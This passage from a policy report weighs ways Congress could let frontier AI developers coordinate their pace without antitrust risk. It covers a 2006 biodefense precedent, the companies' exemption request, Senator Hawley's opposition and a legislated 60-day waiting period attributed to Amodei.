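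Congress could give companies stronger antitrust protection. Under an existing law, companies that register a joint research project face ordinary damages instead of triple damages, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. In 2006 Congress went further for companies developing vaccines and drugs against biological attacks or epidemics. It let them make certain agreements at government-organised meetings if the Attorney General approved the text. A similar law for AI could list the permitted subjects, require an official to attend the meetings and expire after a few years.

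By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises technology companies, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

Amodei's waiting period would not need an exemption. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, each would be obeying the law, as carmakers did when they fitted seat belts, and there would be no private agreement to challenge. The companies would also not gain the influence over one another's plans that Hawley and Ferguson fear.
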